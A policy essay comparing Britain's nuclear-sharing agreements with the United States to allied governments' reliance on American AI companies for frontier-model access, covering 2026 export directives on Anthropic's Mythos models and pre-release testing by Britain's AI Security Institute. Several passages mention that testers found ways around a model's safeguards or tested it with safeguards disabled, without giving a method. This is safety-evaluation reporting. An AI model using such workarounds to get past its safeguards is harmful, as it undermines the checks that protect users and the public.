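# Bargaining with private AI companies instead of governments: what a smaller ally can obtain, and whether the agreement binds

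## What the nuclear agreements gave Britain

A state that depends on an ally for a strategic technology can bargain for a share of the technology or a say over its use, and in the nuclear age Britain bargained for both. Its agreements with the United States government, chiefly those of 1943 and 1958, gave it weapons knowledge, a submarine reactor, enriched uranium and, for a few years, a veto over the use of the atomic bomb. Smaller allies of the United States now face a similar dependence in artificial intelligence (AI). The most capable AI models belong to American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and allied governments sign memoranda and contracts with these companies to use or examine the models.

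Bargaining with a company differs from bargaining with a government because a company cannot change the law that restricts it. When American law forbade something Britain wanted, Britain could ask the president and Congress to amend the law, and they eventually did. An AI company can promise an allied country the use of its models, but its home government (the government with legal authority over the company) can still stop delivery. What can the ally obtain from a company under these conditions, and does the agreement bind the company, the ally that signs it, or the home government? The nuclear agreements are a mixed standard of comparison, because the United States kept some of its promises for decades and abandoned others within three years.

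### The Quebec Agreement of 1943

British physicists were ahead in 1941, and their work convinced American colleagues that a bomb was feasible. That October, President Franklin D. Roosevelt suggested to Winston Churchill that the two countries coordinate their efforts or even run them jointly. The British kept their programme, code-named Tube Alloys, separate. By 1943 the American programme, the Manhattan Project, had outgrown it, and Britain had to negotiate to join.

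The *Quebec Agreement*, which Roosevelt and Churchill approved on 19 August 1943, is a short document with a preamble and five clauses. The preamble gives the reasons for a joint project: pooling British and American scientists would produce the weapon sooner, building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste wartime resources, and the United States was bearing far more of the expense.

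The first clause commits the two countries never to use the weapon against each other. The second requires each to obtain the other's consent before using it against anyone else. Read literally, this gave Britain a veto over a weapon that the United States was building and largely paying for. Britain exercised the right once, on 4 July 1945, when Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson gave British consent to the use of the bomb against Japan. American officials therefore observed the form of the clause in wartime, but nobody can know whether they would have accepted a refusal.

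The third clause forbade either side to give third parties information about the project without the other's consent. Britain, the junior partner, therefore could not trade what it learned with any other country unless the Americans agreed.

In return, the fourth clause let the president specify the terms on which Britain could enjoy any post-war industrial or commercial advantage. Churchill disclaimed any interest beyond what the president might consider "fair and just and in harmony with the economic welfare of the world". The president would both interpret and apply this standard, so in practice Britain had handed the United States control over its future civil nuclear industry.

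The fifth clause set up a Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members, two British and one Canadian, although Canada had not signed the agreement. Subject to the control of the governments, the committee would agree the programme of work in the two countries, keep it under review, allocate scarce materials and equipment, and settle questions about the meaning of the agreement. The clause also set three levels of information exchange. Members of the committee and their immediate technical advisers would exchange everything. Scientists working on the same section of the research would have "full and effective" interchange. The two sides would share information about the design, construction and operation of large plants under ad hoc arrangements, each of which needed the committee's approval. This was the weakest of the three promises, and it covered the plant design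 knowledge Britain would need if it ever wanted to produce bomb material at home.

### How the wartime promises lapsed

The Quebec clauses on collaboration covered only the wartime work of finishing the bomb, so Churchill sought a promise that would last into peacetime. He and Roosevelt agreed on one at Roosevelt's house at Hyde Park in September 1944. The U.S. State Department's *Aide-Mémoire of Conversation Between the President and the Prime Minister* (1944) records that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes should continue after the defeat of Japan, until both sides agreed to end it. Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, and the aide-mémoire did not bind his successor, Harry Truman. When Wilson raised it in the Combined Policy Committee that June, the Americans could not find their copy.

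Britain tried again in November 1945. Truman, the new British prime minister Clement Attlee and the Canadian prime minister Mackenzie King signed a memorandum stating their desire for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. The same talks reduced the requirement of consent before use to one of prior consultation. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a memorandum by the State Department's adviser on atomic affairs, Arneson, records the quarrel that followed. Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own atomic work during the war and deserved the information it needed to resume. Truman replied that "full and effective cooperation" covered only basic scientific information. He said nobody had told him that it meant helping Britain to design, build and run a plutonium plant, and that he had not signed on that understanding.

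The joint committee could not resolve the dispute, although it was supposed to settle questions of interpretation. Its American members objected that Article 102 of the United Nations Charter might require them to register any new agreement, and that publicity would disturb the UN talks on international control of atomic energy. In April 1946 the British suggested that the committee simply record the new terms in its minutes. The Americans, with Canadian support, answered that this too would change the basis of cooperation and that they would have to report it. According to Arneson, American officials also doubted that it was wise to help build plutonium reactors in a country as exposed to attack as Britain would be in another war. The committee referred the matter back to the governments.

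Congress then ended technical exchange with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which prohibited the disclosure of restricted nuclear data to other countries, including allies.

In January 1948 the three governments agreed on a modus vivendi, a working arrangement in the form of a minute of the Combined Policy Committee. The Americans had reopened talks largely because they wanted uranium ore that lay in Britain. The new arrangement replaced the Quebec Agreement and ended Britain's right to be consulted about the use of the bomb, less than four and a half years after Britain had obtained a right of consent. The committee survived with narrower powers over raw materials and general questions. The governments could share information in areas the committee approved, as far as each country's law allowed. They settled on nine areas, and Arneson conceded that, because of the 1946 Act, the United States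 was more restrictive in them than Britain would have liked.

Britain dealt with the US government throughout, and with the president in person. This did not protect it when a new president took office or when a vague phrase was interpreted against it, and an act of Congress overrode whatever remained of the agreements.

### The Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958

Under the 1946 Act, an American president could lawfully offer Britain little. Congress loosened the rules in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and the two countries made an agreement the following year. The agreement (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office treaty archive, 1955) provides for the exchange of atomic information but excludes any transfer of weapons or of special nuclear material, a legal term that covers plutonium and enriched uranium. In 1956 President Dwight Eisenhower's administration went further and agreed to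 share submarine propulsion technology. Members of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy disputed whether the 1954 Act permitted this and whether British security was good enough, and Eisenhower withdrew the offer.

The politics changed in the autumn of 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October and Britain successfully tested a thermonuclear device on 8 November. Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act again in 1958, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July. The preamble, in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy* (1959), describes the amended Act as "enacted with these purposes in mind" and records that both countries had made substantial progress in developing atomic weapons. The agreement came into force on 4 August, after each government had notified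 the other that it had met its statutory and constitutional requirements.

The central promise, in Article I, is that each side will share information, materials and equipment. The main limit is that the side sharing must judge that doing so will promote its own security and pose no unreasonable risk to it. Under Article II, they exchange classified information for defence planning, training, assessment of enemy capabilities, delivery systems and military reactors. Each side also shares information that would improve the other's weapon designs, when it determines that the other needs the information.

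Article III let Britain buy one complete submarine propulsion plant and enriched uranium to fuel it for ten years. The US government undertook to authorise "a person" to make the sale, a term defined to include corporations. The seller could therefore be a private company, and Britain had a treaty commitment from the US government to allow the sale. A country that signs only with an AI company has no such commitment from the company's government.

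The agreement imposed duties in return. Neither side could lower its security standards below those in effect when the agreement came into force, or pass the other's secrets and equipment to a third country without authorisation. The recipient could use what it received only for defence plans in the two countries' mutual interests. Britain had to indemnify the United States against any accident with the propulsion plant, and each side gave the other rights in inventions it derived from shared material. Article V ruled out transferring complete atomic weapons.

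An amendment followed within a year. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told the House of Commons that it would let Britain buy components from the United States, and that under American law it first had to lie before Congress for sixty days, as UK Parliament's *Atomic energy anglo american agreement* records. Later versions of the treaty contain an Article III bis, absent from the 1958 original, on the transfer of parts and nuclear materials. Under its terms, in IPFM's *Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense Purposes* (2014), nuclear material moves in both directions. (IPFM is the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts.)

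*Plutonium and Aldermaston*, an official history published by the UK Government in 2000, gives the quantities traded. Between 1960 and 1979 Britain sent the United States about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium in three exchanges: 0.5 tonnes from 1960 to 1969, 4.1 tonnes from 1964 to 1969, and 0.8 tonnes from 1975 to 1979. In return it received 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 6.7 kilograms of tritium, a form of hydrogen that weapon designers use to increase the power of a warhead.

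Some of the plutonium in the second exchange came from civil power stations. In principle, the 1958 agreement allowed the Americans to use it in weapons, but in 1964 they separately promised not to. This gave Britain some say over the use of what it supplied, though it could not fully check that the promise was kept. According to the UK Government account, British plants reprocessed civil and military fuel together, and records cannot trace particular atoms. The assurance therefore depends on bookkeeping and the American government's word.

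The overall balance favours Britain. Joe Pitt-Rashid, a defence official, accepted in evidence to the House of Lords International Agreements Committee that more materials and goods flow into the United Kingdom than out of it (*Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement*, 2024). He said the agreement had saved Britain a lot of money, though he could not say how much. In his view, the Americans gain from British expertise in nuclear physics and engineering, and from having an ally with nuclear weapons.

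The agreement became indefinite in November 2024. Until then, Article III bis was the only part with an end date, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement*, and the two governments had renewed it periodically, most recently for ten years. The new amendment removed the end date by deleting the words "prior to December 31, 2024". President Joe Biden submitted the amendment to Congress on 29 July 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AUKUS Nuclear Cooperation*, and it entered into force on 14 November.

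The Mutual Defense Agreement no longer expires, but what Britain receives under it is still conditional. IPFM's *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) compares the old and new wording on enriched uranium. In both versions the United States "shall transfer" the uranium, but only in such quantities, at such times and on such terms "as may be agreed". Britain also cannot take a disagreement to a court or an arbitrator. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Agreement* (2024) commits the parties to settle disputes by consulting each other, "without recourse to any dispute settlement mechanisms". Without an expiry date, Parliament also no longer has a scheduled renewal to examine. Pitt-Rashid had called some of the changes housekeeping, but he withdrew the word when the peers questioned him.

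### Why the second agreement lasted

The clearest difference between the 1958 agreement and its predecessors is its standing in American law. Roosevelt's aide-mémoire had no legal standing, the 1946 Act overrode the 1945 memorandum, and objections in Congress blocked the 1956 submarine offer. In 1958 Congress changed the law before the executive signed the agreement. The agreement was also public, and Britain registered it with the United Nations, so no later administration could lose it or claim not to know its terms. The Quebec Agreement was not published in Britain until 1954, when it appeared as a command paper, according to the treaty record in UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943).

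Legal authority only partly explains what Britain obtained, because Congress had to want to grant it. The 1954 Act had already allowed limited cooperation, but Britain got little from it until it had a hydrogen bomb and Sputnik had alarmed the Americans. Britain had also protected its bargaining position in 1949 by refusing an American offer to make bombs available if it curtailed its own programme. The British argued that a first-class power should not depend on others for such a weapon. In 2024, Pitt-Rashid still described the agreement as premised on Britain's status as an independent nuclear power. Britain could have managed without the lasting agreement it secured, though more slowly and expensively.

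The treaty's modest obligations probably also helped it last. Since each side decides for itself what is safe to share, an American administration that became less friendly to Britain could share less without breaking the treaty. Under the original terms, either government could also end the exchange of information, with a year's notice, after the first ten years or at the end of any later five-year term. These options give a government less reason to end the whole agreement. The drawback for the junior partner is that the treaty can stay in force while the benefits shrink.

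### Six elements of a technology-sharing agreement

Together, the two texts contain six things that a junior partner may want or may have to give. These six things can serve as a checklist for judging an agreement with an AI company.

| Element | Quebec Agreement (1943) | Mutual Defence Agreement (1958) |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Full exchange on research; case-by-case exchange on large plants | Classified information, a submarine propulsion plant and its fuel; weapon parts and more nuclear materials after amendment |
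| A say over use | Mutual consent before use against third parties | No say over the other side's weapons; limits on the use of whatever one side hands to the other |
| Secrecy duties | No disclosure to third parties without mutual consent | Minimum security standards; no onward transfer without authorisation |
| A joint body | Combined Policy Committee | None in the text; joint decisions and consultation on particular matters |
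| Something in return | British scientists and research; control over Britain's post-war commercial use | British weapons information and rights in inventions; later, plutonium |
| Authority in US law | The president's approval alone | The Atomic Energy Act, as Congress had amended it |

Neither agreement had all six elements in full. The 1943 agreement gave Britain its greatest influence, through a veto over use and seats on a governing committee, but had the weakest legal footing. By 1958 the legal footing was firm, but Britain had lost the veto and never regained it. An official comparing an AI company's offer with this list should not expect all six in full, since even the closest of allies did not get that from a government. The sixth element needs the most care because it is the only one no company can supply.

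### Frontier models, access and weights

Access also means something different for AI than it did for reactors and uranium. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the same model can write computer code, analyse documents, answer scientific questions and do much else. It stops being a frontier model when clearly better ones appear, so a country that wants to stay at the frontier needs a continuing supply rather than a single purchase. The US government owned the bomb project in the 1940s and could decide to share it, whereas a frontier model normally belongs to the company that trained it. Today OpenAI, Anthropic and Google own their models and sell the use of them to customers around the world.

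A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the company adjusts, using large amounts of data, until the model performs well. The weights are stored as a computer file, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model without asking the company. Some developers publish their models' weights so that others can do this, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the weights of their most capable models.

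These AI companies offer access, meaning permission to use or test a model. The customer usually sends requests over the internet to a model running on servers that the company owns or rents. A government laboratory may receive deeper access than an ordinary customer, such as a version without the usual safeguards, but the model's weights stay on those servers. The company can therefore restrict the service, replace the model with another version or close the account, and its home government can order it to do so.

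The nuclear agreements gave Britain things that were harder to take back than access to an AI model. If the United States had ended its cooperation after delivering the submarine plant, Britain would have run short of American fuel and spare parts but kept the plant. When technical exchange stopped in 1946, British scientists still had what they had learned on the Manhattan Project, and they used it at home. A customer who loses access to a frontier model keeps the answers it has already received but cannot get more. A country with a copy of the weights would be in roughly the same position as Britain with the submarine plant. It could keep running the model as long as it had the computers, but the company's newer models would be better.

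## Who can grant access to a frontier model, and who can withdraw it

A country that wants access to a frontier model depends on both the company and the company's home government, but its agreement is usually with the company alone. In June 2026 the US government barred every foreign national from two Anthropic models, with no exception for allies.

### The companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each decide when to release a model, which customers get it first and which outside bodies may test it beforehand. Neither American nor British law requires them to get a licence before release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models by invitation. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2025), said that AISI worked "in voluntary collaboration" with developers and had examined more than 30 models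 since November 2023.

AISI cannot stop a release. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a House of Lords debate on 16 June 2026 in which a peer said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of two new Anthropic models and that Anthropic had released them anyway. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models before launch but did not address the claim about its findings.

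OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Since October 2025 its business has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors, and a safety committee of its board can order the company to hold back a release. Microsoft owned about 27 per cent of the business at the time of the reorganisation.

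Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is also a public benefit corporation. Under the structure it announced in 2023, a Long-Term Benefit Trust acquires the right to elect most of the board. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* noted that Google is a competitor and an investor. Amazon is another large investor.

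Allied governments have no formal role in either structure. A public purpose may make directors sympathetic to an ally's concerns, but both companies are incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to consider that purpose.

Google DeepMind is different because its headquarters are in London, where it started in 2010. Google bought it in 2014. Google belongs to Alphabet, an American holding company whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control most of the shareholder votes. British law applies to DeepMind's premises and staff, and Britain could in principle apply its own export controls to technology that leaves the country. However, Britain has no right to use the models, because Alphabet owns them, and Alphabet's management has to obey American law. In a report on AI testing in October 2026, The Indian Express described Britain as a country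 without a major AI developer of its own.

American restrictions could even apply to researchers in DeepMind's London laboratory. The June directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. If Washington sent Google an order in the same terms, many of DeepMind's researchers would need a licence to work on a model they had helped to build. DeepMind's location would not prevent such an order, though the damage to an American company might deter Washington from sending it.

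### What Washington can do

The US government can influence access in several ways, and only some of them have the force of law.

| Instrument | What the government can do with it | Whether the company can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Export control directive | Require a licence before foreign persons receive a technology | No, though it can sue |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | Examine the most capable models before other partners do | Yes; participation is voluntary |
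| Defense Production Act | Compel a company to supply the government | Doubtful; the government threatened Anthropic with it in February 2026 |
| Government purchasing | Stop buying from the company and press contractors to do the same | It can accept the loss of business or sue |
| Informal request | Ask the company to delay or narrow a release | Yes in law, at some risk to its relations with the government |

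The executive order asks companies to submit models for safety testing for 30 days before general release, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied to shorten it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that the US government would see "covered models" before any other trusted partner, and that a classified threshold determines which models are covered. An ally that has been promised a model therefore cannot tell in advance whether the US government will review it first. RUSI contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, whose published articles set out when EU officials may demand information about a model or evaluate it.

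RUSI also doubts how voluntary the scheme is. A company that wants government contracts, or fears an export control directive, has good reason to take part. Several times in 2026, companies changed their plans after a request they could legally have refused, which supports this view.

### The Pentagon dispute

The year's first confrontation concerned the American government's own use of Anthropic's models. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model family, since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful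 purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage national security systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

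Anthropic sued the Defense Department on 9 March over being designated a supply chain risk (Beck 2026, *Anthropic Sues Defense Department Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*). In a separate case the following month, a court refused to suspend the designation while it heard the dispute. The judges weighed the financial risk to one company against the danger of interfering with military procurement during a conflict, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

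Anthropic won most of its claims in the California case on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, denied it a hearing and misapplied the supply-chain statute. NPR expected the government to fight the ruling (*Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*).

The case shows that an AI company can defy its home government and win in court, although it took Anthropic six months. The ruling offers an ally little protection, because Lin based it on Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process and did not rule on export controls. The government also remains free to choose its suppliers.

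Once Claude runs inside an American national security system, Anthropic has no back door through which to tamper with it and cannot directly monitor how the government uses it. An ally that uses the ordinary commercial service has no such protection.

### Mythos before the directive

Anthropic announced a preview of a new model, Mythos, on 7 April 2026. Mythos was unusually good at finding software flaws, which helps attackers as well as defenders, so the company gave it only to about 50 organisations that manage critical infrastructure. It then proposed to add about 70 more. The White House opposed the expansion on security grounds, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *White House Opposes Anthropic's Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Some officials also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve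 the additional organisations without slowing down the government's own use. If they were right, allies seeking access would have to compete with the US government for computing power as well as get permission.

Anthropic later sought approval for a new list. Two White House officials told the Washington Post that they had approved 111 organisations and then learned that about 50 others already had access (*How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, carried by The Spokesman-Review). One of the 50 was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A person close to Anthropic said it quickly revoked the company's access, and denied that it had withheld the name of a partner with access. All three spoke anonymously, and the story gives no evidence for the suspected ties. If the account is right, a firm in an allied country lost access because American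 officials suspected it, before the government had issued any order.

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against misuse, to the public in early June. Three days later, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent the company an export control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone but kept its other models available. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

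Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. It argued that the method was narrow and had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It also complained that the letter gave no details of the national security concern. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, disputed this account on social media, alleging that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem when the administration raised it.

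Anonymous sources disclosed more than the public statements did. White House officials told the Washington Post that Amazon had warned them about the flaw, and that they had been considering export controls for weeks because of the dispute over Mythos users. A source told Semafor that officials also suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos, which nobody has confirmed on the record. An ally judging whether this could happen again would want to know which reason was decisive, because a company can fix a software flaw more easily than a loss of trust.

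### The legal grounds

The Commerce Department sent an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence. The department does not have to publish a rule first, so an ally has no draft to comment on and may learn of the restriction only when the service stops.

The letter cited two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the Commerce Department to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. American export law also treats releasing controlled technology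 to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so the directive could apply to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Mayer Brown considered the directive novel in several ways. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. A January 2025 rule had covered weights, but the Trump administration had chosen not to enforce it. The regulations define technology as information required for the development, production or use of an item, and the letter did not identify the item.

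The department also treated remote use of a model as an export, although the customer never receives the weights. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had concluded that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown took the bill as a sign that the department did not yet have this power.

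The geographical scope was also new, because the department used a military intelligence provision that concerns particular countries to require licences for every foreign person. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

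Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5 and claimed a contractual right to use it, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). On 23 June it sued the US government in Washington to have the directive vacated, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act. Legion dropped the case once Anthropic had restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's lawyers. The suit therefore did not settle whether the government may cut off remote access to a model, and a company or ally planning for another directive has to assume that it may.

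### How the restrictions ended

The government first relaxed the controls on 26 June. In a second letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. A source told Reuters that more than 100 organisations regained access (*US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026). According to Chatham House, all of them were American. Fortune (2026) reported that the letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5.

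OpenAI announced the same day that it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it shared the partners' names with the authorities. It described the limit as a short-term step. The government does not appear to have needed a directive, as the order to Anthropic two weeks earlier had given OpenAI good reason to cooperate.

Lutnick withdrew the export licence requirement for both Anthropic models on 30 June, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. According to DW's summary of the letter, Anthropic had promised in return to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic also offered the US government expanded early access, according to an account of the settlement linked in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access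 to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The restrictions lasted 18 days and ended with the US government having a stronger claim to see new models first.

### What happened to the allies

After weeks of negotiation with Anthropic, the European Union received an offer of access to Mythos in early June, according to Chatham House, but lost it within days. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been invited to join the early users and then learned that it would get no access. ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, but by then Anthropic had released a successor, Mythos 5.1.

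Britain reportedly spent the weekend after the directive asking the White House for an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that a source quoted in the Telegraph gave the request "zero chance". Officials indicated that any relaxation was more likely to apply to all countries. In the Lords debate, the minister said only that the government was in touch with Washington and monitoring the situation. The officials were partly right, because the first relaxation favoured American organisations but the second applied to everyone.

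EU and American officials discussed a "trusted partner" scheme for allied countries, but Washington made no commitment at the time, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks*. G7 leaders met Trump and AI executives, including Amodei, at their June summit in Evian, but RUSI reports that they did not discuss the directive and reached no firm conclusion.

Some early users kept the Mythos preview throughout. Cisco and Dragos, two American companies, told Bloomberg they still had it. The Next Web, relaying their statements, noted that the directive apparently let Anthropic decide which existing users could continue, and that the company had not explained its criteria. Two firms and one European agency are too few to show how Anthropic chose, but they suggest that a company keeps some discretion even under a directive, and that an ally should ask how the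 company would use it.

### AISI's exclusion and return

After July no public order prevented Anthropic from giving its models to foreign testers. Even so, AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released it to approved partners on 1 September. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the Financial Times broke the story from anonymous sources and that it caused concern within the British government. AISI then confirmed the main point in a published letter. According to The Indian Express, AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

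Anthropic did not explain its decision publicly. It may have followed an American request or acted out of caution after June. At that point, access depended on the company, and the British government pointed to continuing access elsewhere. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only days earlier.

The reported restriction widened later that month. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new models on 22 September, and Politico reported that the White House had asked them not to share the models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Reuters reported in *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) that the aim was to ensure American systems were secure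 before partners received the models. An unnamed senior official told Politico that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. Neither company answered Kelly's request for confirmation.

On this account, Washington wanted to test first and did not rule out British testing afterwards. But a delay can have the same effect as a refusal when the purpose is to test before deployment. AISI can still study a model after release, but it can no longer warn the company of a flaw before the public has access to the model.

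An ally waiting its turn also depends on how quickly American officials work. The Commerce Department's testing centre has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

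The White House reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph story that Reuters relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately commented. The firmest evidence of AISI's return comes from Narayan, who confirmed the same month that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so his statement does not establish whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. Asked about access to frontier AI systems, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

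By December AISI was publishing results on OpenAI's newest model. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards disabled. OpenAI said AISI had tested a version of the model before release, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

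Outsiders will probably learn of any future exclusion late, if at all. In January, Narayan told Parliament that the government gives no running commentary on the models AISI tests (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In August he defended the voluntary system but did not rule out legislation (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, 2026). Parliament could give companies a stronger reason to submit their models by making testing a condition of selling them in Britain, but it could not oblige the US government to let companies submit them.

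## What a smaller country can offer or withhold

A law that made testing a condition of sale in Britain would influence an AI company only if the company valued its British customers enough to comply. Anything else a country might offer must also matter enough to the company. An asset gives a country bargaining power if the company would struggle to find it elsewhere, and the country keeps that power after signing an agreement only if it can still withhold the asset.

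| What the company wants | Could it get this elsewhere? | Can the country withhold it after signing? |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and data-centre sites | Yes, though sites with power available soon are scarce | Hardly, once a centre is running; extensions, yes |
| Government custom | Yes, from other customers | Yes, when a contract or payment falls due |
| Market access | Not that market, but others may matter more | In law, yes; the country's own firms would suffer |
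| Testing skill | Partly, from the US government and private testers | Yes, since each new model needs new tests |
| Supply-chain inputs | Sometimes not for years | Yes, at the risk of American retaliation |
| Favourable rules | Usually | Yes, unless the government has promised to keep them |

### Sites, electricity and rules

AI companies train and run their models in data centres, buildings full of specialised chips. A one-gigawatt centre needs the output of a typical nuclear power plant. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modelled the value of a 100-megawatt centre in ten countries and found that speed mattered most. A one-year delay would reduce an American centre's lifetime value of roughly $10 billion by about $543 million. Doubling the electricity price would reduce that value by $441 million, and removing state tax incentives by $338 million. The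 exact figures are tentative because companies keep much of the relevant data private.

The typical time from project approval to first operation ranges from 22 months in the United Arab Emirates to 42 in Germany. It is 24 months in the United States, 34 in Britain and 40 in South Korea. These estimates exclude early planning and any delay from the war in Iran. Cutting a year from the wait would probably be worth more to a company than a typical tax break and cost the public less.

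Companies also buy computing capacity wherever it is ready. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take all the capacity of a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, more than 300 megawatts, and expected to have it within the month, according to *Anthropic's compute week*, a blog post by sensemaker that cites the company and Bloomberg. An ally offering a data centre that will open in three years has to compete with deals like this.

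Favourable rules on planning, tax or copyright are easier to find, because many governments compete to offer them, but a lack of them can still end a project. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that OpenAI had backed out of a planned British data-centre project, citing copyright and energy prices. A government can repeal a favourable rule, so a cautious company will offer less in return or ask for a guarantee.

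No ally is likely to attract a whole company. Anthropic depends on American investors and American computing capacity, and it believes that the present moment is decisive for AI. For these reasons it would turn down an offer to relocate, argues Leicht, in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*

### Customers and testers

Government contracts bring a company revenue and prestige, so a government can threaten not to renew them. But the US government stopped buying from Anthropic in February 2026 and could not make the company drop its restrictions on military use. The same threat from a smaller customer will probably achieve less. A smaller country can use its business more effectively to obtain a particular service than to change the company's policy.

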